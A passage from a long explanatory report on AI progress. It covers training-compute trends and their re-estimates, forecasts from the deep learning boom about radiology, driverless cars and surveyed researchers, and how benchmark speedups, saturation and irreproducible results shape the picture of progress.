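OpenAI estimated compute in two ways, and AlexNet illustrates both. The first method counts the operations in training. Running one image through the network takes about 0.75 billion multiply-and-add steps, each of which counts as two operations. Training takes about three times as much work as running the network, and the team made 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Multiplying these numbers gives about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. The second method multiplies the hardware's speed by the training time. Two graphics cards, each rated at 1.58 × 10¹² operations a second, ran for about five and a half days. If they worked at a third of their rated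 speed, the total is again about 5 × 10¹⁷.

OpenAI aimed to get each estimate right to within a factor of two or three. A factor of three is only 1.6 doublings, so such errors hardly matter over a 300,000-fold rise, which is about 18 doublings, and they matter less than the choice of systems.

### Good news or bad news for AI progress

OpenAI argued that the trend was a reason to prepare for systems far more capable than those of 2018. Its chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five more years.

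Garfinkel argued the opposite in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*. If compute had grown faster than people realized, each doubling had produced less progress than they thought. Progress would also slow once developers could no longer afford to keep increasing compute. Garfinkel noted that people usually see rapidly rising research costs as a bad sign in other fields, such as drug development. The argument assumes that observers already knew roughly how capable AI systems were. If they had underestimated capabilities as well as compute, each doubling may have produced as much progress as they thought.

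The trend was too expensive to last long. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) estimated that AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million and that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that pace, the largest experiment would cost $20 billion, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google, within 3.5 to 4.5 years. In *AI and Compute*, Lohn and Musser (2022) calculated that by June 2026 a single training run on the trend line would cost more than the US economy produces in a year. If the compute a dollar buys doubled every two years, that point would come only eleven months later.

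### The 2022 re-measurement

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) collected estimates of training compute for 123 systems going back to 1952. Each system had to advance the state of the art and meet at least one test of importance, such as having more than 1,000 citations, but it did not have to be large for its time.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
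|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16–31 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5.0–6.2 months | 4.4-fold |
| September 2012–December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 months | 2.8–6.2 months | 9.5-fold |

Growth in training compute clearly sped up around 2010, and the faster growth lasted at least twelve years. The researchers saw no sudden jump when it began, and the later doubling time barely changes if the new period starts in 2012 instead.

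OpenAI's rate is equivalent to 3.5 doublings a year, compared with 2.1 in the longer record. Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022), a summary of the paper, concludes that many analyses based on OpenAI's figure overstated the pace about twofold.

The last row of the table supports OpenAI's calculation. Over the same years, with twice as many systems, the doubling time was still 3.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues offer two explanations. Growth may have slowed after 2017. Or a few companies may have started a separate series of very large models in late 2015, beginning with AlphaGo, that used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other systems. These models fall near the end of OpenAI's period, so they make its trend line steeper.

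The researchers prefer the second explanation but are not confident in how they separated the large models from the rest. They first picked out the large models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold to match. Without those models, the doubling time for 2012 to 2017 is 4.5 months, with an interval of 3.2 to 7.8 months that includes the longer-run figure.

Trends over only a few years depend heavily on which systems are in the dataset. The doubling time for all systems was 4.5 months from December 2017 to February 2022, compared with 5.7 months over the whole record. Growth looks faster in each half of the record than over the whole because the fitted line for the first half ends at about 10²¹ operations, while the line for the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹. This drop is probably because the later sample includes more small systems.

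### The slowdown at the frontier

By 2024, Epoch AI had 333 training compute estimates for models released since 2010. Compute for notable models as a whole had grown 4.1-fold a year, with no clear break. For frontier models, which Epoch defined as those among the ten largest by training compute at release, growth averaged 6.9-fold a year up to June 2020. But a line with a bend in early 2018 fitted the full frontier record much better than a straight line, and growth after the bend was about 4.2-fold a year.

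*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), an earlier analysis, included only models with at least a tenth of the previous record holder's compute and also found a slowdown. A trend line with a bend scored 32 points better than a straight one on the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), where a difference of 5 to 10 points already counts as strong evidence.

The 4.2-fold estimate leaves out two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI treats them as outliers because most of their compute went into playing games to produce training data. The table shows the results with and without them. It also shows the results when the trend line can jump at the break as well as change slope.

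| AlphaGo Master and Zero | Jump allowed? | Date of break | Range of dates | Yearly growth after it | BIC (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | No | January 2018 | October 2016–August 2019 | 4.2-fold | 201.5 |
| Left out | Yes | August 2018 | September 2014–June 2020 | 4.8-fold | 203.2 |
| Counted | No | January 2018 | December 2016–January 2018 | 3.3-fold | 201.4 |
| Counted | Yes | June 2018 | December 2016–April 2019 | 4.4-fold | 195.1 |

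If the two trend lines have to meet, including the two programs lowers the estimated recent growth rate from 4.2-fold to 3.3-fold a year. Both programs used far more training compute than other models of 2017, so they raise the end of the first line and the start of the second, which makes growth look faster before the break and slower after it.

When the Go programs are counted, however, the fit with a jump is better by 6 points and gives a recent rate of 4.4-fold. If we use the better fit in each case, the recent rate is nearly the same with or without these programs. Including them mainly affects whether the record shows a bend in early 2018 or a break with a jump a few months later.

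A comparison of single models is even more sensitive to the starting point. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Training compute grew 2.4-fold a year if measured from AlphaGo Zero, which took about 1.6 × 10²³ by OpenAI's count, and 4.9-fold a year if measured from the largest other model in May 2018, an image classifier that took 8.7 × 10²¹.

Even AlphaGo Zero's compute is uncertain. A more recent table by Epoch AI lists it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ operations, about 250 times less than OpenAI's estimate. The lower figure probably covers only the updates to the network and leaves out the games the program played against itself. Using that figure, compute grew about 1,400-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 5.8 months. Whether those games count as training can therefore change the doubling time as much as adding about 100 systems did.

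The fast early trend appears even without AlphaGo Zero. By OpenAI's estimates, compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to Google's translation system of September 2016. But OpenAI multiplied its estimate for the Google system by about 32 to roughly account for the larger dataset used for the commercial version. Without this adjustment, the doubling time is 5.4 months.

### Five more years at each rate

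Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. Brockman expected that rate to continue for five more years, which would have multiplied compute about 200,000-fold. At 4.2-fold a year, compute would grow about 1,300-fold in five years.

Actual growth was much closer to the lower figure. Training compute grew about 2,300-fold from the image classifier of May 2018 to GPT-4, a little under five years later. Over the same period, the faster rate would have produced about 150,000-fold growth and the slower rate about 1,100-fold.

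GPT-3 was already far below OpenAI's trend when it appeared in May 2020. Extending that trend from AlphaGo Zero gives a model with about 300 times as much compute. Lohn and Musser drew their trend line lower, so GPT-3 fell short of it by only a factor of five or six. They described the trend as more or less intact up to that point.

Growth has not slowed much further since then. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on November 5, 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 4-fold to 6-fold. At 5-fold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. This estimate follows the five largest language models, while the 2024 analysis followed the ten largest models of any kind, so the change from 4.2 to 5 is not evidence of a new acceleration. As of September 2026, the largest known training run was Grok 4's, which used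 about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, roughly a billion times as many as AlexNet's.

### Why growth could be so fast before 2018

Epoch AI suggests that experiments before 2018 were small compared with the hardware and money available, a gap researchers call a compute overhang. Once developers saw that larger networks worked better, they could increase compute quickly by using more existing chips. Beyond about 10²² operations, they needed large dedicated clusters and better chips, which take longer to build. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation.

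The number of chips per training run grew more slowly after 2016. AlexNet used two chips in 2012. According to OpenAI, most large results used one to eight chips until 2014 and 10 to 100 over the next two years. Rahman's *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016* lists a Google project with 800 chips in 2016 and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 16,384 in 2024. The largest number of chips rose about 400-fold in the first four years, but only about 20-fold in the next eight. This comparison overstates the slowdown, though, because the 2016 project used its chips to train thousands of small networks instead of one large one.

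Developers could use part of the slack only after training methods improved. Before 2016, adding more chips to a training run soon brought little benefit. New methods, such as processing much larger batches of examples at once, then let developers use many more chips productively.

There is less evidence that money ran short. If AlphaGo Zero cost $10 million, it used about 0.06 percent of the $16.6 billion Alphabet spent on research and development in 2017. Alphabet could have paid for much larger training runs, so a shortage of suitable clusters, or of engineers to operate them, is a more likely limit.

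If slack explains the early growth, a field that starts far below the frontier should grow unusually fast and then slow when it catches up. Language models fit this pattern. Epoch AI found that compute for notable language models grew 9.5-fold a year from 2017 to 2024. Among the ten largest, growth slowed to about 5-fold a year around mid-2020, when language models reached the size of the largest models in other fields. This is the best support for the explanation so far, but it is only one case.

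Each company's training compute should also have grown more slowly after reaching about 10²² operations, whatever the year. The records for individual companies are too sparse to test this. For Google DeepMind, one statistical test favours a break around 2018 and another favours a straight line.

The most direct evidence would be the companies' own accounts of how many chips they had and what share their largest training run used. Under the slack explanation, that share should have climbed steeply until about 2018 and then levelled off. If it was still small and rising after that, something else slowed the growth.

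Sevilla and colleagues list several other possible causes. The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 came too late to explain a break in 2018, although it may have slowed growth afterwards. Companies may also have trained large models without publishing them, which would make the slowdown look larger than it was.

Longer training runs have been another source of growth in compute, but they may soon reach a limit. Epoch AI estimates that they have provided about a third of the growth since 2018. Training time for frontier language models has risen about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because developers would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. On current trends, training runs will reach that length around 2027, and compute will then grow more slowly unless developers add chips faster.

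## Predictions made from the 2012–2016 gains and how they turned out

The gains in image recognition, speech recognition and Go between 2012 and 2016 led people to forecast what AI would do next and by when, and many of those dates have now passed. Computers did not take over whole jobs, such as reading medical scans or driving, as soon as forecast. They did reach milestones in programming and mathematics earlier than AI researchers had forecast, in one case by about 25 years.

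### Hinton and the radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of AlexNet's three creators, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, although it "might be 10". Gans, who was in the audience, recalls that the two other AI researchers on stage, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, did not object. The argument seemed strong because radiologists interpret images and deep learning had just transformed image recognition.

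Gans separates Hinton's prediction from his advice, which was plainly wrong. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has increased its radiology staff by 55 percent since 2016, to 400 radiologists, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* cites a US government projection that radiology employment will grow 5 percent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 percent for all occupations. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, which does not suggest a surplus of radiologists.

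The prediction about accuracy held up better, at least for mammograms. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish randomized trial with about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, while pairs of radiologists without it detected 73.8 percent, and false alarms did not increase. Interim results had also shown that AI support cut reading workload by 44 percent. But the trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that AI alone would outperform radiologists.

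Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He now expects AI to make radiologists more efficient and accurate. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) describes a Mayo Clinic radiologist who saves 15 to 30 minutes on each kidney image with an AI tool she helped develop.

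### Promises of driverless cars

Company executives were just as confident about driverless cars. In January 2016 Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, wrote that in about two years an owner in Los Angeles would be able to summon a car from New York, according to Al-Sibai's *This 2016 Elon Musk Prediction About the Future*. A Baidu executive said in 2015 that the company would sell driverless cars to Chinese consumers by 2020, according to Gizmodo. General Motors promised to mass-produce cars without steering wheels or pedals by 2019, one of several such promises that Rinehart (2024) lists. None of these three predictions came true on time. The Conversation puts venture capital investment in the technology at more than $100 billion by 2021, so lack of money was not the obvious problem.

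Driverless taxis are now an ordinary service in some places. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, reached 14 US cities in September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). That month it completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone, about 51,000 a day (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Its cars drove nearly half their miles there without a passenger. Waymo estimates that its cars have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*).

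The forecasts were years too early, and the result differs from what the companies promised. Musk had promised a privately owned car that could cross the country by itself, whereas Waymo operates a fleet in selected cities.

### Why good scores did not replace workers

The benchmarks tested only part of each job. Recognizing a pedestrian is one step in driving, which also requires predicting what the pedestrian will do and choosing a safe response. An ImageNet entry could also win with a 3 percent error rate, and its mistakes harmed no one.

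Rare cases matter far more in a service than in a test. At 51,000 rides a day, a serious mistake on one ride in 10,000 would mean about five serious mistakes a day. Fortune reports that California barred Waymo from freeways in November 2026 after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even an AI system more reliable than a skilled radiologist will make some mistakes that people would not. Someone therefore has to check its decisions, which uses up some of the time it saves.

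Liability is probably another cause of delay. Radiologists are responsible for the reports they sign, and drivers for the crashes they cause. If software works alone, the company that makes or operates it takes on more of that risk and needs much stronger evidence of safety than a record benchmark score. It is hard to say how much of the delay this explains.

Even when AI saves time, employers may not need fewer people. In an invented example, radiologists spend 40 percent of their day reading scans, and AI cuts that reading time by 44 percent. The work per patient falls by about 18 percent. If the number of patients then rises by 25 percent, the hospital needs 3 percent more radiologists than before. The experts CNN interviewed attribute the actual growth in jobs to an ageing population and greater demand for scans.

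### What AI researchers expected in 2016

Hinton's and Musk's predictions are famous partly because they failed, so they can't show how often forecasters were too optimistic. A survey with questions fixed in advance is a fairer test. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey from May and June 2016, which asked 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences when AI would reach various milestones. Most had noticed the speedup, with 67 percent saying progress had been faster in the second half of their careers and only 10 percent saying it had been slower.

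The survey covered 32 specific tasks. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could get AI to do it within a year. Each researcher gave three points on a probability curve, and the team fitted a curve to each researcher's points and averaged the curves. The table shows when the average probability reached 50 percent for five of the tasks.

| Task | Median forecast | Outcome |
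|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | Early 2020 | 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | Early 2022 | Not by February 2023 |
| Write simple algorithms in Python | Mid-2024 | By February 2023 |
| Beat professional testers on all Atari games | Early 2025 | 2020, on the standard 57 games |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2050 | 2025 |

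The poker date refers to Pluribus, a program that beat professionals at six-player poker. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) that its model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam contest, on which the best human score was 90. The Atari entry depends on what "all" means, because many more than 57 games exist.

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 tasks in February 2023 and judged that AI had achieved 10 of them, with a plausible range of 7 to 15. The researchers' probabilities implied about 9. He also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Perfect forecasts score 0, and answering 50 percent to everything scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. Their score would have worsened to about 0.27 if all their dates had been 1.5 times more distant,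 and to 0.29 if they had been 1.5 times closer.

The total was about right partly because errors in different fields cancelled out. Levermore lists eight tasks with a median forecast date no later than the end of 2021. AI had achieved four of them, but not the three game tasks (*StarCraft*, *Angry Birds*, and Atari games after only 20 minutes of practice) or the one robotics task, folding laundry. AI had also already achieved six tasks with later forecast dates, five of which involve producing text: transcribing speech, writing Python, answering two kinds of difficult question, and explaining moves in a game.

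Some of the missed games may reflect a lack of interest more than difficulty. If no well-funded laboratory tries to master *Angry Birds*, nobody finds out whether one could have done so within a year. Levermore also had to make subjective judgments about several tasks, and he warns that accuracy over six years may be weak evidence of accuracy over thirty, a warning the Putnam forecast supports.

### How later surveys moved

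In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, surveyed 296 researchers and found a large change for language. The median date for an AI-written *New York Times* bestseller had moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of Transformer models such as BERT. (The 2059 date comes from reanalysing the 2016 answers with a new averaging method. The original paper gave 2049.)

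The expected date for AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people barely changed at first, from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2060 in the 2022 survey. It was also 2060 in the 2019 survey, which used a slightly easier definition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the date then fell to 2047 in October 2023, within about a year of ChatGPT's release. Expected dates for 21 of 32 specific tasks also moved earlier between 2022 and 2023.

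In the journal version of that paper, however, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare 18 task forecasts with those from 2016 and find that 15 had moved later and 3 earlier. The questionnaire may account for part of this shift, because the later surveys repeated every task from 2016, including some that AI could arguably do already, and asked how many more years each would take.

All these dates depend on how the question was worded. In 2023, researchers asked to name the year by which human-level AI would have an even chance of arriving put it 17 years away. Those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put the even chance 34 years away. Asking about automating all occupations instead of all tasks moved the date from 2047 to 2116, although the two events seem nearly the same.

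Forecasts for mathematics still lagged well behind progress. The 2023 respondents expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81 percent chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040 and another quarter gave it 30 percent. OpenAI published a solution to one of these problems, Navier–Stokes, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

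Underestimates have remained common. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the 18 months of progress up to October 2026. Superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

### A review of the trends in January 2017

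In *Performance Trends in AI*, the blogger srconstantin used performance records to examine whether deep learning had raised results in each field above the earlier trend.

| Field | Conclusion in January 2017 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Clear jump in 2012, now slowing | The jump did; srconstantin withdrew the slowdown |
| Speech recognition | Clear jump in 2011, still far from human accuracy | The jump did; machines matched ordinary transcribers on phone calls that year |
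| Chess and Go | No clear jump | For chess, but not for Go |
| Language tests | No gain above the trend | Only until 2018 |
| General systems | No sign of them | As a description of 2017 |

On Go, srconstantin gave too much weight to AlphaGo's extra hardware and data, which explain only part of its lead. AlphaGo's successors soon moved much further ahead while using fewer chips.

srconstantin speculated that deep learning might suit sights and sounds better than concepts and symbols. The evidence on language behind this guess was sound. Programs that didn't use deep learning had improved in a roughly straight line on analogy questions from a US college entrance test, reaching the level of an average applicant. Neural networks had entered question answering in 2014 without beating the trend, and the best program for recognizing paraphrases used an older statistical method. The guess failed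 within two years, when pretraining on large amounts of text produced rapid gains in language.

The review also concluded that recent progress gave no reason to think deep learning would soon lead to general AI. The systems of the time supported that view. A program that had learned to play *Breakout* moved its paddle in jerks and did not place it where the ball would land, so it had apparently not learned how balls bounce. But the general systems that followed grew out of language modelling, in a field where the review had found no effect of deep learning.

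The conclusion that progress in vision had slowed was the first to be dropped. srconstantin withdrew it in February 2017 after replotting the image results on a logarithmic scale, where only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, may have levelled off. srconstantin then predicted that more computing power and data would keep bringing steady gains on narrow tasks, "at least for a while". This was roughly right for ImageNet, although the gains had slowed since 2015.

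### What the trends could predict

The most accurate forecasts extended past results on a single task by a few years. Hiroshi Yamashita's 2011 projection of when Go programs would reach superhuman play was off by about a year, and srconstantin's corrected forecast for vision also held up. Error curves were not enough to predict when a profession would end, because they left out rare cases, responsibility and the rest of the job. They also didn't show which field would speed up next. The flat language trend of 2016 accurately reflected the methods then in use, but pretraining was about to replace them.

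## What the earlier speedups have in common

Most of the seven speedups lasted a few years, and then progress slowed for different reasons. In the table, Go represents games because chess had no comparable speedup, and reading tests represent language because translation scores do not convert into a rate.

| Case | Fast years | Jump or faster trend | Why it ended | Where progress went next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
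| Image classification | 2011–2015 | Faster trend | Ambiguous labels and some real slowing | Lower cost for the same accuracy |
| Speech recognition | 2011–2017 | Faster trend | Few errors left on phone calls, and some real slowing | Meetings and more varied recordings |
| Face recognition | 2013–2018 | Unclear from three tests | Little room left on mugshots | Side views |
| Go | 2015–2017 | Jump, then faster trend | AlphaGo ratings stop | Open programs and resistance to attacks |
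| Image generation | May–September 2018 | Short burst | Largely a one-time gain from scale | Diffusion models |
| Reading tests | 2018–2021 | Faster trend | Scores near the ceiling | General language models |
| Training compute | 2012–2017 | Faster trend | Probably no idle hardware left | Slower but steady growth |

### How long the fast phases lasted

Five of the seven fast phases lasted three to six years, while Go's lasted two years and image generation's lasted four months. Some of these lengths are rough. The face recognition phase starts and ends on NIST test dates, and the figure for Go is a minimum because the AlphaGo ratings stop in October 2017. Training compute could count as a much longer case, since it has kept growing at least fourfold a year, compared with 1.5-fold before 2010.

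The length of a speedup on a benchmark depends heavily on how much room the test leaves for improvement. Suppose the best system starts with an error rate of 30 percent and the answer key is wrong on 3 percent of items. The measured error rate can then fall roughly tenfold, or 3.3 halvings. That takes 4.7 years at ImageNet's pace of one halving every 17 months, 3.6 years at the 13 months of SQuAD 1.1, and 1.7 years at the six months of SQuAD 2.0. We should therefore expect speedups of about three to six years on tests of this difficulty. Their length is little evidence of how long the underlying progress could have continued.

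Models have approached the maximum score faster on recent tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that tests meant to stay difficult for years now saturate within months. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, leading models gained 30 percentage points in one year. But a fast rise in score does not necessarily mean that the error rate is falling at a record pace. *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) cites a rise from 33 to 70 percent within 15 months on PhD-level science questions. At that pace, the error rate halves every 13 months, the same as on SQuAD 1.1 and SuperGLUE.

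### Whether the ceiling of the test ended them

A ceiling was the main reason for the slowdown in two of the seven cases, reading tests and mugshots. It explains only part of the slowdown on ImageNet and Switchboard, because progress also slowed on related tests with more room for improvement. Go ratings and training compute have no known ceiling, and image generators were far from one in 2018.

A larger sample gives only weak support to the idea that benchmarks become saturated on a regular schedule. Akhtar and colleagues took most of their 60 language benchmarks from the reports that AI developers publish with new models. If benchmarks usually became saturated after three to six years, few of the new ones and nearly all of the old ones should be saturated. In fact, 43 percent of those less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, a difference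 that chance could explain.

However, the old benchmarks still in use may be unusual. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) examined 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used to test their models. Companies tended to report a benchmark less often, or drop it, once their models scored well on it. As saturated benchmarks disappear from company reports, the old ones that remain look more durable.

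The number of saturated benchmarks also depends on the method. Akhtar and colleagues compare the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the expected error, which they calculate as if a 10,000-item test had only 100 items. They sort benchmarks into five saturation categories, and with the ordinary error formula only 18 percent stay in the same category, although their order changes little.

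Deveci and Ataman used a simpler rule, counting a benchmark as solved once a model scored 80 percent, and found that models had solved 27 of the 52. Of the unsolved benchmarks, 15 dated from 2025, eight from 2024 and only two from before 2023. A score of 80 percent can still leave plenty of room for improvement, so these figures show how quickly models reach high scores rather than when progress stops.

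Keeping test data secret did not clearly help. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, but their sample had only four private ones. Similarly, NIST's mugshot test lost most of its room for improvement even though no vendor ever saw the photographs.

### Whether progress really moved elsewhere

In most of the cases, something kept improving after progress on the main measure slowed. This pattern is hard to disprove because every field has many measures, and someone looking back can choose one that was still improving. A fairer check uses the most closely related tests, and progress often slowed on those too, as it did on ImageNet's localization task and CallHome. Face recognition kept improving quickly on side views but not on border kiosk photographs.

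Image generation and language are better evidence that a new method can keep progress going. FID kept falling at about the same pace after diffusion models replaced GANs. General language models improved on MMLU almost as fast as specially trained models had improved on narrower reading tests. Training compute is the clearest exception, since its growth slowed and no substitute measure sped up.

### Jumps in other technologies

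The AI Impacts survey covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as ship size, explosives and book production. In 20 trends, at least one advance was worth ten or more years of earlier progress, and in 15 at least one was worth a century. Many of these trends were too short or noisy to support a firm conclusion, and only 12 had a jump of a century or more that clearly broke with an established trend. On average, such jumps accounted for 14 percent of a trend's total progress, so most of the gain came in smaller steps even in this collection of dramatic cases.

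Neither of the survey's two AI trends, image recognition and chess, had a jump equal to even ten years of progress. The AI speedups are notable mainly for the fast progress that followed the first surprising result.

Other technologies show a similar link. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, counted 15 trends with a sharp change in their rate of progress. In 14 of them, a change coincided with a jump. Those 14 were among the 20 trends that had jumps, while at most one of the 18 trends without jumps had a sharp change. For example, a new superconductor in 1987 was 140 years ahead of the trend in maximum operating temperature. The record had been rising by 0.41 kelvin a year, and after the jump it rose by 5.7 kelvin a year.

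Grace calls this a quick observation that needs checking. The method creates part of the link, because it counts a steep rise between two widely spaced records as a jump even if progress was smooth in between. The survey also found 88 jumps in those 20 trends, many of which may have left the rate of progress unchanged.

Some jumps were followed by long periods without further progress. The steamship *Great Eastern* of the 1850s weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and apparently nobody built a larger one for forty years. Builders in ancient Egypt raised the height record from 13 to 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly 4,000 years.

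The number of jumps in the ship records also depends heavily on the curve one expects. Measured against straight or exponential trends, the tonnage of British warships jumped eleven times. Measured against a curve that rises more and more steeply towards infinity, it never jumped by more than ten years' worth of progress. However, that curve implied ships of unlimited size in the late 1860s, which is impossible.

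Jumps were most common in trends that measured a single feature of a product. AI Impacts found them in 13 of 16 such trends, but in only two of six that measured overall performance. A benchmark score is probably closer to a single feature. This would fit radiology, where a sudden gain in image recognition did not bring a sudden gain across the whole job.

Surveys of past trends can also end too early to show a change. Grace's 2013 study of six areas of algorithms found mostly small improvements that formed fairly smooth curves. According to AI Impacts, its machine learning records showed steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy, but faster recent progress on some vision tasks. Deep learning had just begun to spread when the study appeared.

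### Thousands of benchmarks

Ott and colleagues took their benchmarks from Papers With Code, a public database of AI results, and used a program to group the record curves by shape. The least common shape, at 22 percent of the curves, was a burst after a nearly flat stretch, which is the shape most like the popular account of deep learning.

The grouping does not account for the size of the gains. The program rescaled every curve to run from 0 to 1, so a benchmark that improved by one point can have the same curve as one that improved by forty. A curve may also flatten at the end for several reasons, including a true ceiling, a lack of new ideas or a loss of interest.

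A record can also look steady because it starts after a speedup. Ott and colleagues use ImageNet as their example of steady growth, although the most famous speedup happened on that benchmark. Their record probably has too few results from before AlexNet to show the slow years. Many other "steady" curves could also start too late.

The database is also missing some record-setting papers, which can make a smooth curve look like a series of jumps. To estimate how many, the team checked 365 papers chosen at random from the 7,595 on 20 datasets and found 14 that set a record. At that rate, about 291 of all the papers set records, and the database had 95 of them, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could be between about a fifth and three fifths.

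The famous cases come from a few heavily used benchmarks. The most popular 10 percent of language datasets and 5 percent of vision datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. When few teams work on a benchmark, a method that would work may go untried for years. Ott and colleagues found no reliable pattern in the timing of gains and concluded that progress on benchmarks is hard to predict.

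### Fields where the reported gains mostly disappeared

Steady progress in published papers is sometimes an illusion. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, tested 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 that train a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for image search. They used the same network for every method, tuned each one equally without using the test images, and averaged the results of ten training runs. The table gives the share of images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the right class.

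| Images | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best method from 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Products | 73.1% | 76.2% |

Many papers had reported scores more than twice as high as the 2006 method's. The real drop in the error rate over 13 years was about 20% on cars, 12% on products, and zero on birds. Musgrave and colleagues attribute the difference to researchers giving new methods better networks than the old ones had, tuning them on the test images, and copying low scores for the old methods from a 2016 paper that had implemented them badly.

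The audit compares only the training objectives. All 14 methods started from a deep network already trained on ImageNet, so the field benefited from deep learning. But it wrongly credited new objectives with gains that came from better networks and tuning, much as Lucic and colleagues had found for GANs.

In recommender systems, which suggest products or films to users, even the benefit of deep learning was doubtful. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) tried to reproduce 18 deep learning methods presented at leading conferences from 2015 to 2018 and succeeded with only seven. Properly tuned simple methods, such as recommending what similar users liked, often beat six of those seven. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five 54 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for the neural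 method.

A larger version of the study gave much the same result. In *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) could reproduce 12 of 26 methods. Older and simpler methods matched or beat 11 of those 12, and the twelfth was clearly better on only one dataset. The results don't cover the 14 methods whose code or data were unavailable. The team also retuned the old methods but mostly kept the published settings for the new ones, which may have favoured the old ones slightly.

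Small tests are another source of false progress. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests, changing only the random seed. Scores varied by 5 to 15 percentage points. One of the tests has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by more than three points.

Weak comparisons cannot explain most of the seven speedups. ImageNet's organizers and NIST scored every system under the same conditions, and Go programs played one another directly. Weak comparisons are a more plausible explanation for the speedup in image generation, because teams chose their own settings and often measured their own results.

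### Seven cases remembered for their drama

AI Impacts (2019) gathered about ninety suggestions for its survey, many from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. The seven AI speedups are likewise the ones people remember. A speedup that faded within a year is less likely to be remembered, so these seven probably lasted longer than average.

Choosing fast periods also makes a later slowdown more likely. The fastest stretch of any record is partly luck, such as two good ideas appearing in the same year, so the next stretch will usually be slower even if nothing in the field has changed. The clearest example is the four-month burst in image generation, after which FID has taken about two and a half years to halve each time.

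### Why seven cases count as fewer

Most of the cases also share a cause, deep learning on graphics chips. The charts in *What Does an AI Revolution Look Like?*, a short blog post from Entropic Thoughts, show object detection, speech recognition and image recognition all turning upward around 2012.

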